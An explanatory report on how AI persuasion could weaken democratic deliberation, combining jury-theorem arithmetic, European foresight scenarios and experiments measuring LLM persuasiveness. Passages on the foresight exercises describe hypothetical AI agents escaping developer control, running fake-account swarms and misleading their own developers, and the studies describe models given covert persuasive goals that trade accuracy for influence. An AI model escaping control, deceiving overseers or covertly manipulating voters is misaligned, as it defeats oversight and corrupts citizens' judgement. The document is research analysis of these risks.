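# Democratic deliberation under widespread AI persuasion: scenarios for the 2030s

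## What is democratic deliberation, and how could AI persuaders damage it?

Democratic deliberation is the exchange of reasons among people about a shared decision before it is made. It happens in legislatures and citizens' assemblies, and more loosely in newspapers and on social media. The idea goes back to fifth-century Athens, and its modern revival owes most to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Until recently, people did all the arguing. Now AI assistants, which are general-purpose chatbots, also explain policies and compare candidates. AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction, can post, reply and adjust their message as they go. By the 2030s, such systems may do much of the arguing, advising and campaigning that people do today. How much harm that could do depends on what deliberation contributes to a decision.

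### What deliberation is for

The American philosopher Joshua Cohen described a democracy that justifies its basic terms through "public argument and reasoning among equal citizens" (quoted in Fabienne Peter's *Deliberative Democracy*). Gutmann and Thompson's *What Deliberative Democracy Means* (2004) breaks the idea into parts. Citizens and their representatives owe one another reasons that the others can understand and could accept. The process ends in a decision that binds everyone for a time but stays open to challenge.

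Voting adds up the judgements that people form or change through deliberation, and nobody has to explain a ballot. A democracy needs both, and Gutmann and Thompson concede that deliberation almost never produces agreement by itself, so another procedure, usually a vote, has to settle the decision.

Their best example comes from Oregon, where in the early 1990s a state commission ranked several hundred medical treatments for its public health programme, mainly by cost and benefit. It ranked capping a tooth well above removing an appendix. After a public outcry, the commission held community meetings, revised the list and took it back to the public. Most observers thought the new list was better. When legislators saw which treatments the budget would still cut, they found more money. Oregon got what deliberation is supposed to provide: a better-informed choice, claims judged on their merits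 rather than their backers' bargaining power, and a result that the losers have some reason to accept as legitimate. But the poor patients whose care would be rationed were mostly absent from the meetings.

The standard objection to the deliberative ideal is that real politics has never met it. Cohen partly agreed. He acknowledged, in a passage reproduced in Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009), that his model, like Habermas's, assumes away inequalities of power. Scale is another problem. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, note that citizens' assemblies typically seat 50 to 200 people, while the social media platforms that reach everyone else reward outrage. They conclude that AI could help by summarising thousands of contributions or translating between participants.

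The objection is right that estimates of the damage from AI should start from politics as it is, which falls far short of Cohen's ideal. But even poor deliberation has some value. Gutmann and Thompson discuss the American debate before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which each side distrusted the other's motives and the government's main stated reason later proved false. Because the government had publicly committed itself to a reason, its critics could hold it to that reason afterwards. A democracy can lose this kind of accountability even if it never came near the ideal.

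### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Researchers use "persuasion" broadly, to mean any attempt to change what someone believes or does. Deliberation depends on one kind, rational persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines this as influence with transparent goals that works through relevant facts and sound reasons, so that it succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation, by the same study's definition, deliberately bypasses or degrades the listener's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The distinction matters politically because manipulation appears to undermine the consent on which democratic legitimacy rests (Noggle, 2021, *Manipulation in Politics*).

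Stating the distinction is easier than applying it. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, manipulation means influencing people towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding. That covers a hidden sales pitch but misses a guilt trip, whose target usually knows exactly what is going on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sets out the main rival accounts, and each runs into counterexamples:

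- If manipulation means bypassing reason, then either almost nothing counts, since few tactics switch reasoning off entirely, or far too much does, including graphic warnings about smoking.
- If it means trickery, nagging and peer pressure escape, because they can work without deceiving anyone.
- If it means pressure short of coercion, the definition leaves out the pure con.

Noggle's political test case is the "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 American presidential campaign, which showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion. People often cite it as a typical example of manipulation, but it is hard to say what was deceptive about its appeal to fear.

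AI adds two difficulties of its own. One is that it can use true facts to serve a hidden aim. Earlier experiments that Akbulut and colleagues review found that AI persuades mainly by supplying a lot of information, which seems like a legitimate way to influence people. But in one arm of their own experiments, they gave a model a covert goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive. Such a model can say nothing false and still choose every fact to suit a purpose the listener doesn't know about. Its argument is honest in the sense that its statements are true, but not in the sense that its goals are transparent.

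The other difficulty is that most accounts of manipulation assume a manipulator who intends to manipulate, and nobody is sure whether an AI system intends anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists several responses: drop the requirement of intent, call the machine's influence merely "manipulation-like", or blame designers who took too little care. It also describes a test from the political theorist Keith Dowding, under which persuaders in a deliberative democracy may appeal only to reasons they themselves accept and emotions they share. If an AI agent will argue either side on request, it fails this test or the test does not apply to it.

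No existing definition settles these cases, so it helps in practice to ask separately what a persuader does and what effect it has. Akbulut and colleagues separated the two and found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how likely it was to change people's beliefs or behaviour. A rule against manipulative tactics might therefore do little to limit influence, and influence can damage a collective decision even when nothing is wrong with any individual conversation.

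### What copying does to a majority

The clearest account of how this happens starts from a result that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters, *n*, choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter is right with the same probability *p*, which is above one half, and the voters are independent, meaning that one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. Then the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows, and approaches certainty. The formula sums the chances of every winning count:

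P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which *k* voters are right.

If 101 voters are each right 55% of the time, an average of 55.55 of them vote correctly, with a standard deviation of about 5. A majority needs 51 votes, about one standard deviation below that average, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 such voters, it is right more than 99.9% of the time.

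Now suppose 30 of the 101 voters stop judging for themselves and copy a single source, which is also right 55% of the time, so no individual voter becomes less accurate. When the source is right, its 30 followers vote correctly and the other 71 voters need to add only 21 correct votes, which they practically always do. When it is wrong, those 71 must supply all 51 correct votes. They average 39 and reach 51 about three times in a thousand. The majority is therefore right about 55% of the time, hardly more often than the source alone.

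| Voters copying the source (of 101) | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 84% |
| 10 | 75% |
| 20 | 59% |
| 30 | 55% |

A more accurate source doesn't necessarily help, because AI advice can make each person who follows it more likely to be right and still make the majority more likely to be wrong. If the source is right 70% of the time, each of the 30 copiers does better by following it, but the majority's chance of being right still falls from 84% to about 70%. The source would have to be right about 84% of the time to leave the group no worse off. For 1,001 voters with the same share of copiers, it would have to be right more than 99.9% of the time.

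How much copying is too much? Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, works with a standard model in which each voter follows an "opinion leader" with probability π and otherwise judges alone. Write Δp for the margin by which independent voters favour the right answer, here 55% minus 45%, or 0.10. When the leader is wrong, the independent voters produce a lead of (1 − π)Δp for the right answer and the followers a swing of π against it. The right answer wins in a large electorate only if the lead is bigger than the swing, which rearranges to Karge's limit:

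π < Δp / (1 + Δp)

For these voters the limit is about 9%. Karge also shows that if the leader is exactly as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two votes equals π². At the 9% limit, that correlation is about 0.008, which would be hard to detect. The limit is higher for more competent voters, reaching 23% for those who are right 65% of the time.

Consulting several AI systems may not restore the lost independence, since different models tend to make the same mistakes. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) gives estimates for pairs of openly downloadable models from different families. If each model is wrong 20% of the time, even a committee of unlimited size would be wrong roughly 4% to 18% of the time, depending on how strongly the models' errors are correlated.

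The theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer, and much of politics concerns values, for which philosophers dispute whether correct answers exist. It also assumes that voters judge independently, but they never have, because they read the same news and share the same blind spots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* concludes that, under realistic assumptions, even a huge electorate can be only as reliable as the evidence it shares. The 84% figure therefore does not describe any actual electorate, but the example is useful for comparing the same voters with and without a common source.

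Deliberation may have a similar problem, because people who talk to one another also stop judging independently. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) modelled voters with no information of their own who repeatedly copy or oppose whomever they meet, alongside a few committed leaders who never change their minds. This contact could leave the majority less accurate than if everyone had listened to the leaders alone, and networks built around a few heavily connected hubs did worse than those where people mostly deal with their neighbours. But the voters in this model don't give each other reasons. In real deliberation, people share evidence as well as conclusions, so each judgement rests on more evidence, and the gain in accuracy can outweigh the loss of independence. People who only copy conclusions lose independence without that gain. Much of an AI persuader's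 effect on accuracy would therefore depend on whether it encourages people to share evidence or to copy conclusions, and it could do either.

### Five routes to damage

Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, divide the effects of AI into those on what citizens know when they choose, those on the machinery of elections and government, and those on the principles underneath. Persuasion works mainly on what citizens know, though its effects can reach the principles. It could do damage by five routes:

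- **Faked opinion:** operators use AI swarms, sets of AI-run personas that coordinate while posing as separate people, to create a synthetic consensus, a false appearance that many independent people agree.
- **Shared advisers:** so many people form their views with the same few AI assistants that the assistants' errors and leanings become the electorate's.
- **A persuasion race:** campaigns compete to out-persuade each other with AI, and arguments survive because they move people, whether or not they are sound.
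- **Withdrawal and delegation:** citizens give up on public argument, or hand their part in it to AI agents.
- **Lasting power:** a party, company or government turns an advantage in persuasion into a hold on power that later voters cannot undo.

These routes rest on different assumptions. Faked opinion requires a deceiver and exploits what Enríquez and colleagues call correlation neglect, the habit of treating repeated information as if each repetition came from a separate source. Shared advisers can do damage without a deceiver. The jury example describes this case almost exactly, and it applies equally to honest and biased assistants. A persuasion race does harm only if the rival efforts don't cancel out. People could withdraw merely because they suspect their online opponents are machines, even if few of them are. Lasting power is the gravest of the five because it removes the chance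 to reopen a decision later, which Gutmann and Thompson treat as the safeguard against every other mistake.

### Scenarios and forecasts

Each route is a family of scenarios. A scenario is a consistent account of how a future could come about, with no probability attached. For example, by 2033 most voters in some country might consult the same two assistants before a referendum on pensions. Both assistants misread the same clause, and the measure passes because voters misunderstand it. Readers can test a scenario by asking whether its steps fit together and what each one assumes. Even an unlikely scenario can be worth studying because it shows where a safeguard would be needed.

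A forecast gives a probability or an estimate for a defined outcome by a stated date. A made-up example is "There is a 20% chance that, by the end of 2033, a majority of voters in a national survey will say they asked an AI assistant how to vote." Readers can check it after 2033. One result proves little, since an event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, but a record of many forecasts shows whether a forecaster's probabilities deserve trust. Conditional forecasts give the chance of an outcome assuming that something else, such as rapid AI progress, has happened. Nobody can score them if that condition is never met.

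People easily mistake a detailed scenario for a likely one because detail makes a story more convincing. But each added step can only lower the chance that the whole scenario comes true. A scenario with five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has about a one-in-three chance of happening as described. The general outcome can be more likely, since other sequences of events may also produce it, and a forecaster has to count those too.

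## How do foresight teams build scenarios of democracy in the 2030s?

Anyone can make up a scenario like the pension referendum, but foresight teams spend months on theirs and consult dozens of experts, partly to find futures that one author would not have thought of. Three recent European exercises that bear on the 2030s each used a different method. A team at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, collected early signs of change and traced their consequences. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, worked with a small group of experts on contrasting histories of the years up to 2035. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, listed combinations of conditions and discarded most of them. None of the three made AI persuasion the main cause of any outcome, partly because of their methods.

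### From early signs to four futures

Dujardin, Goran and colleagues (2026), in *Futures of EU democracy*, started from three challenges: citizens' weakening support for democracy and engagement in it, the declining quality and resilience of its institutions, and the impact of AI. Most teams would have projected these trends forward. This one looked for developments that cut against them. The idea comes from dialectics, in which a prevailing state of affairs (the thesis) meets its opposite (the antithesis) and something new comes out of the clash. The three challenges served as the thesis. For the antithesis, the team went through more than a thousand "signs of new", which EU institutions had gathered over sixteen months, kept 62 and grouped them into nine emerging issues:

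- **Support and engagement:** changing values among young people, a wider range of social groups seeking representation, and new ways for public authorities to talk to citizens.
- **Institutions:** forms of citizenship beyond the nation state, the growing popularity of unelected experts, and "liquid democracy", in which people either vote on an issue themselves or lend their vote to someone else.
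- **AI:** AI as a facilitator of political deliberation, AI as a go-between for politicians and voters, and people's efforts to regain control over algorithms.

The signs include the Finnish tax office's jokes on social media, young people buying phones with few functions, and a suggestion that personal AI assistants could vote on their owners' behalf.

More than 80 experts then discussed the nine issues in three workshops, one for each challenge. They mainly used the futures wheel, a diagram with an emerging issue at the centre, its direct consequences in a ring around it, and further consequences in a second and third ring. One item can lead to several others, including opposites, so the outer ring holds many outcomes that could not all happen together. The wheel on AI in elections, for example, began with voters who ask an AI system whom to vote for and politicians who campaign through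 AI doubles. Political contact then became more personal and more young people took part. One path led to automated representatives and shrinking parties, and another to a "zombie society" of apathetic citizens. For each wheel, the experts voted on the best and worst outcomes and outlined what would lead to them.

Dujardin and colleagues then looked for outcomes that recurred on different wheels, joined the ones that could plausibly occur together, and put them in chronological order. This gave them four storylines, and they added each leftover outcome to the storyline it fit best. In a final workshop, about 50 people worked out how decisions would be made in each scenario and how five invented characters would fare in it. An AI tool, GPT@JRC, helped draft parts of the scenarios.

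When an outcome appears in many scenarios, it shows that experts readily think of it, which is only weak evidence that it will happen. Experts who read the same research tend to imagine the same consequences, so their judgments are not independent, much like those of voters who copy one source.

### How each of the four goes wrong

All four stories run to 2050, with the 2030s as the stretch in which they diverge.

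*AI-facilitated direct democracy* is the most hopeful scenario. The EU attracts investors and developers in the 2020s and pays for publicly owned AI systems that citizens help to design. In the 2030s people also get new places for face-to-face debate. By 2050 their wearable devices send them daily requests to vote, and AI turns their answers into policy options. The weakness is that people can't give every request their attention, so they vote blindly, automate their votes or lend them to others, and stop checking. Policy then follows the algorithm or an active minority, although officially it reflects everyone's views.

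*Citizen pushback* begins with technology companies controlling the digital systems that democratic processes depend on. During the 2030s fewer people vote or deliberate, and governments use citizens' input mainly to build "synthetic populations", simulated publics that officials can consult instead of the real one. Late in the decade people protest, governments side with the companies, and some citizens leave to form self-governing communities, often off-grid. Governments later try to win them back. Democracy survives, but some regions are far more democratic than others, fringe movements run armed groups, and people inside and outside the communities no longer share sources of information.

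In the *technocratic overreach* scenario, parties that cannot agree on a coalition in the late 2020s appoint unelected experts to govern. The share of such technocrats in office across the EU had already risen from 9.5% in 2000 to 14.2% in 2020. Services improve in the 2030s, and people come to judge governments by results alone. Parliaments, courts and the media lose influence, and by the 2040s so do elections, which leaves nobody able to correct the executive's mistakes. Because people support the government only for its results, it also has little support left when an outside shock makes those results worse.

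The *Big Tech power grab* depends on the longest chain of events. The EU fails to enforce its data and content rules in the late 2020s. By the mid-2030s the mainstream media have disappeared, and each citizen relies on a personalised feed that promotes consumption and confirms a particular worldview. Populist governments short of money use the companies' tools first to poll citizens, then to mobilise them, and eventually to govern. In the 2040s the companies buy large amounts of government debt and use it to control public policy. Citizens still vote on proposals, but the companies pick the proposals in advance, and citizens vote with tokens they earn through obedience and consumption.

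Dujardin and colleagues call the four scenarios "extremes" and say they are neither probable futures nor predictions. *Democracy under pressure* (2026), a short summary by the EU Policy Lab, which ran the study, describes them as "plausible futures". The descriptions are compatible if "plausible" means coherent, a much weaker claim than "likely".

### Three pictures of Germany in 2035

The German exercise was smaller, and part of the period it covers has already passed. Freihse and Unzicker published the results in *Digital Discourses and the Democratic Public Sphere 2035* in August 2024, after six months' work with twelve experts from government, journalism, research, technology and civil society. They chose scenarios that were internally consistent and as different from one another as possible.

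In "Deliberative Renaissance", Germany reforms its schools and migration policy. Regulators make platforms rank content partly by its value for debate, AI moderates online discussion well, and a 30-hour working week gives people time for more than 100 citizens' councils. In "The Smart People's Home", a government app starts with paperwork in 2026 and gradually expands to include public broadcasting, social media and votes on bus routes. Its users are civil and well informed, but they lose interest in any large political question. In "The Viral State", fear of migration and attention-driven feeds bring the right-wing populist AfD to power in 2029. The party builds a state news portal with its own social network, makes critics less visible and wins an absolute majority in 2033.

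Many of these events have dates, so some can already be checked. In "The Viral State", the governing coalition loses its majority after a failed confidence vote in 2024, and the AfD wins 15% in the 2025 election. Germany's chancellor did lose a confidence vote in December 2024, and the AfD won about 21% two months later. Neither result is strong evidence for or against the scenario's central claim, that feeds built to hold attention distort what voters believe and push them to the right, because a party can do better or worse than 15% for many other reasons.

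### Combining conditions

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* (2025) covers AI development as a whole. Its team began with 25 factors that could change major policy decisions and cut them to nine that were as independent of one another as possible. They turned each into a yes-or-no condition with a stated threshold. For example, "Powerful open-weight models" is a yes if anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and "Clear front-runner" is a yes if one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors.

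Nine such conditions can combine in 2⁹, or 512, ways. Foresight practitioners call this approach morphological analysis. Nobody wants to read 512 futures, so the team looked at conditions in pairs and threes and struck out combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. They ruled out, for instance, an escalating AI race between the United States and China in a world where AI cannot yet speed up AI research. Excluding a single pair like this removes a quarter of the list, or 128 combinations. The team sorted what was left into about ten groups and revised them with the help of 20 outside experts. They ended up with five scenarios, each with two endings:

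- **Plateau:** progress stalls, and smaller, cheaper models spread widely.
- **Big AI:** a few American companies sell capable agents and come to dominate the market.
- **Diplomacy:** an AI agent escapes its developer's control, and governments start to cooperate on safety.
- **Arms race:** the United States and China treat AI as a military asset.
- **Take-off:** AI systems improve themselves faster than people can follow.

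This method has an advantage over the futures wheel because it forces a team to consider combinations that nobody would have thought of and to give a reason for dropping them. The Centre for Future Generations, for example, left out the case in which powerful open models spread and nobody misuses them on a large scale. The team did this because it judged misuse more relevant to policymakers and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because it thought the case unlikely. That is a sensible choice for planning, but it means that readers can't infer how likely disaster is from the number of disasters in the final set. It also removed one of the futures in which deliberation might have survived unharmed.

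Political persuasion appears explicitly in one of the nine conditions, which is whether safeguards are good enough to prevent large-scale misuse. Under this condition, the Centre for Future Generations lists "very effective political persuasion" alongside cyberattacks and bioterrorism. The safeguards count as insufficient if misuse kills more than a million people, does more than 100 billion in economic damage or changes election outcomes by more than 3%.

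A number is useful, but this condition is hard to use for studying deliberation. A stolen election and an engineered pandemic get the same answer, so the method cannot vary one without the other. The condition also covers only misuse that the developer did not intend, so it leaves out a company that uses its own assistant to sway voters, as well as the errors of an honest assistant that nobody is misusing. Finally, the 3% would be very hard to observe, because vote counts do not show how people would have voted if no AI system had tried to persuade them.

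### What the three exercises leave out

All three teams relied on expert panels, wrote their scenarios as stories, and chose them for contrast or policy relevance. None assigned probabilities, though the Centre for Future Generations considered doing so before deciding against it. The scenarios differ more in how readers can use them.

| Exercise | How the team chose its scenarios | Role of AI persuasion | What a reader can check |
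|---|---|---|---|
| Dujardin and colleagues | Outcomes that recurred across futures wheels | A hopeful sign and a listed risk | Little, since most steps have no threshold |
| Freihse and Unzicker | Consistency and contrast | Almost none | Dated events, but hardly their causes |
| Centre for Future Generations | Combinations of nine conditions | A side effect | Thresholds and listed assumptions |

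The hopeful sign in the first row is research in which conversations with AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. It is there because Dujardin and colleagues treated emotive, personalised messaging as part of the existing problem, then looked for signs that pointed the other way. Such a search is more likely to find AI that corrects false beliefs than AI that spreads them. Harmful persuasion appears later, as a risk in several of the workshop results and in the tailored feeds of the Big Tech scenario, but the plot depends on who owns the infrastructure.

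In the German scenarios, AI moderates debates, ranks posts and produces deepfakes, while human influencers do the persuading. The Centre for Future Generations comes closer to depicting persuasion by AI in one ending of Plateau. A research group strips the safeguards from a freely available and "very persuasive" model in December 2027, and disinformation campaigns flourish, though most of the story is about hacking. In Diplomacy, the escaped agent runs something very like an AI swarm. It sets up thousands of fake social media accounts and fills them with emotional posts, then uses them to promote a cryptocurrency. In Take-off, agents mislead their own developers first as they become more persuasive.

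The gap is large, though it is not a fault in the teams' work, since they had other questions to answer. Nobody in the three exercises estimated how much an AI system's argument changes a listener's views, how many people such arguments reach, or what happens when both sides use AI. None of the scenarios covers a persuasion race between campaigns, one of the five routes to damage.

The Centre for Future Generations did the best job of stating its assumptions. Each of its scenarios opens with a list of them, and the list for Plateau includes the assumption that AI agents keep losing track during long, multi-step tasks. By December 2026, however, agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Readers can therefore set Plateau aside, at least as written, without waiting for 2029. It is much harder to say what evidence would count against a scenario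 in which "trust" gradually "erodes".

The European Commission's *Futures of EU democracy* workshop set contains one test that an auditor could already apply to any public consultation. According to a card on real and token participation, participation is authentic only if citizens' input can alter policy decisions, constrain those in power and produce a visible response.

### A form that evidence can test

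Each of the five routes to damage can be written as a scenario that keeps the think tank's explicit conditions and adds what the three exercises lack. The form has four parts:

- **Who acts:** the people or organisations whose choices drive the scenario, and what they want. "AI" is rarely a sufficient answer, because somebody runs the system or has decided to rely on it.
- **Through what channel:** the place where the influence reaches people, such as the replies under a post or a chat with an assistant.
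- **What must be true:** each assumption as a separate claim that evidence could contradict, with a number where possible.
- **What early sign would show it happening:** something that people could observe before the damage is done, and would be unlikely to observe if the scenario were wrong.

The automated voting in the direct-democracy scenario is an example. The actors are voters who lack the time to consider every ballot and the public body that runs the voting system. The channel is a setting that lets AI vote on the voters' behalf. The scenario assumes that the law allows this, many people turn the setting on, few of them review the results, and the AI's votes differ from those the same people would cast after thinking about the issue. The last assumption matters most, because if it were false, the automation would save time without changing the votes. A city could test it by asking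 a random sample of users to decide a few issues themselves and comparing their answers with the AI's votes.

An early sign would be that, in the first places to allow automated voting, the share of votes cast automatically rises while the share of those votes that anyone reviews falls. Growth in the number of people who ask AI about politics would be weak evidence, because it is likely in almost any version of the 2030s, including those in which deliberation improves.

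## How persuasive are AI systems in conversation?

Many experiments have measured how much an AI system's argument persuades its reader, something the foresight teams did not estimate. The results have changed quickly. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled earlier studies comparing AI-written messages with human-written ones and found practically no difference in persuasiveness. By June 2026, AI systems were beating world-champion debaters in text chats with paid volunteers, though that result depends heavily on how fast the AI can write.

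### The standard experiment

Nearly all of this research uses the same design. Participants, usually recruited and paid through an online platform, rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign each person to either a text conversation of several minutes with a persuader or a comparison group. In the more careful studies, the comparison group also chats with an AI, but about a nonpolitical topic. Everyone then rates the statement again, and the persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, adjusted for their initial ratings.

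Suppose both groups start with an average of 45, and afterwards the persuaded group averages 59 and the comparison group 46. The effect is 13 points rather than 14, because one point of the change would have happened anyway. People often answer a question a little differently the second time they are asked.

An average effect of 13 points could mean that everyone moved 13 points, or that one person in four moved 52 and the rest did not move. The result of a vote depends mainly on how many people switch sides, so some researchers report the change in the share of people who support a policy. That change is also given in percentage points, so the two measures are easy to confuse.

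### AI against expert persuaders

The hardest test so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They ran four experiments, three of them on British policy questions. Across 18,978 conversations, either a person or an AI tried to persuade 6,923 participants, who were not told which they were talking to. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

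The researchers gave the human side substantial advantages. Besides 132 members of the public, they recruited the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The fourth group was professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

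After the debaters lost, 43 of them came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then used about 50% more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could easily be chance.

| Human persuaders | Their own effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
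|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Even the most persuasive person, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, against 13.9 for AI. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

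These may not have been the best human persuaders. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, distinguishes professional ability from "peak human" ability and gives Bill Clinton's in-person political conversations as an example of the latter. Clinton might be less persuasive over text chat. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that their persuaders were strangers to their audience, whereas much real persuasion happens between people who know each other. So AI was more persuasive than skilled strangers in text, which still matters because campaigns already send billions of text messages in each election cycle.

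### Speed and volume

A debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. To test how much this mattered, the researchers held some of the AI systems to the debaters' pace and length. Those systems lost their lead over the coached champion debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of less than two points either way. The debaters may even have been more efficient, because their conversations were shorter and, by a rough calculation, they got the same result with about a fifth fewer words.

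Hackenburg and colleagues think more words persuade people because they contain more factual claims. They used software to count the checkable statements in each conversation, and found about 37 for the AI at full speed and about 12 for the slowed version. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained almost 90% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for it, the researchers detected no difference between human and AI persuaders. They call the measure "claim density", which is slightly misleading because it is a total for the whole conversation. The slowed AI made more claims per hundred words than the full-speed AI but persuaded people less.

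The study does not establish how the claims persuade people. Each one might add a little to the case. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Or people might take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. This matters for deliberation because in the first two cases people are responding to reasons, while in the third, weak arguments would persuade them as well as good ones, if there were as many.

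The third explanation is harder to dismiss because inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied, and they felt they had learned just as much from false claims as from true ones. Rational persuasion depends on the listener's scrutiny, and participants reading one 300-word reply after another have little chance to scrutinise the claims. The experiment also had no opponent, journalist or neighbour who might catch the errors later.

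The evidence does not establish that the number of claims explains the AI's persuasiveness. When the researchers slowed the AI, they also changed the length of its responses, so the experiment shows that volume matters but can't separate the effect of speed from that of length. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, but the researchers did not assign the number of claims at random.

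Some of AI's lead comes from study conditions that handicapped the humans. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, with good reason, because participants might have pasted in AI-generated text, but a real campaign worker can use prepared answers. The debaters also had to type, at about 34 words a minute, while ordinary speech runs at around 150. An AI on the telephone has to slow down to a pace that listeners can follow. If the lead comes from volume, it should shrink considerably in a phone call, which would be easy to test.

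### What raises persuasiveness, and what it costs

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports an earlier and larger project on why some AI systems persuade better than others. In it, 76,977 British adults talked to 19 models about 707 political issues. The researchers varied several factors at once, including the model, its training and its instructions, and estimated the separate effect of each.

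| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several draft replies (openly downloadable models) | 2.3 |
| Training the model with ten times as much computing power | 1.6 |
| Personalising the argument | 0.4 |

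The researchers tried three ways of personalising messages, and none added more than a point to the persuasive effect. One gave the model each participant's age, gender, party and own explanation of their views. The small gain is surprising, because many people's main fear about AI persuasion has been messages tailored to a voter's psychology.

To pick from several drafts, the researchers trained a second model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model chose the one it scored highest. This method raised the effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to about 9, level with a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. A developer's safeguards on its best models therefore do little to stop somebody who is willing to use a slightly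 worse one.

Telling a model to use facts and picking its most persuasive drafts both tended to make it less accurate. Among models trained for conversation in the same way, the larger ones were more accurate. Overall, the fact-checking system rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining all the most effective settings would shift opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% for the average system in the study.

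Lying doesn't appear to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but persuaded no more people. David Rand, an author of the study, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*: "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." The likelier explanation for the false claims is that a model pushed to make many claims runs out of accurate ones. If so, the loss of accuracy could shrink as models become more reliable. In the 2026 contest with experts, some models were already more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate.

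Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), however, found no overall gain in persuasion when they used the same instruction to produce information-heavy arguments for American participants in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. The instruction raised the share of people won over by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17 to 20 percentage points, but cut the figure for OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20 to 11. Conversations with many named sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others, while conversations in which the AI urged people to act, for example by calling their state representative, were much more persuasive.

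Cause and effect may be reversed in that last pattern, since an AI is more likely to suggest a phone call to someone who already seems to agree. The drop for GPT-5 is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned the instruction at random. Their experiments covered only two issues, compared with 707 in the British study, but they show that adding more facts doesn't work for every model. The best evidence that volume matters is still the experiment that slowed the AI down.

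### Candidates and campaign advertisements

People give up an opinion on a policy more easily than a preference between candidates. In a December 2025 *Nature* study, Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether AI could change candidate preferences during real campaigns. Before the 2024 American election, 2,306 citizens exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They knew it would try to persuade them. The conversations raised support for the AI's candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Vargiu and Nai (2025) in the same issue.

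The AI influenced its candidate's opponents more than supporters, and was more persuasive when it discussed policy than personality. Science in Poland reported that the policy conversations moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris and likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump. Polskie Radio put these effects at roughly four times those of video advertisements in earlier experiments. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the study, describes similar results from the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In all three countries, the AI made more inaccurate claims when it argued for the candidate on the right, although the researchers had told it to stick to facts.

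The team also tested persuasion on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, and there the effects reached double digits. Most Americans had spent years forming a view of Trump but had probably thought little about regulating psychedelics. AI persuasion is therefore probably most effective in referendums on unfamiliar questions, like the pension vote imagined earlier, and least effective in contests between famous politicians. A 3-point shift in a rating is also not the same as a 3-point shift in the vote, since somebody who moves from 20 to 23 will still vote the same way.

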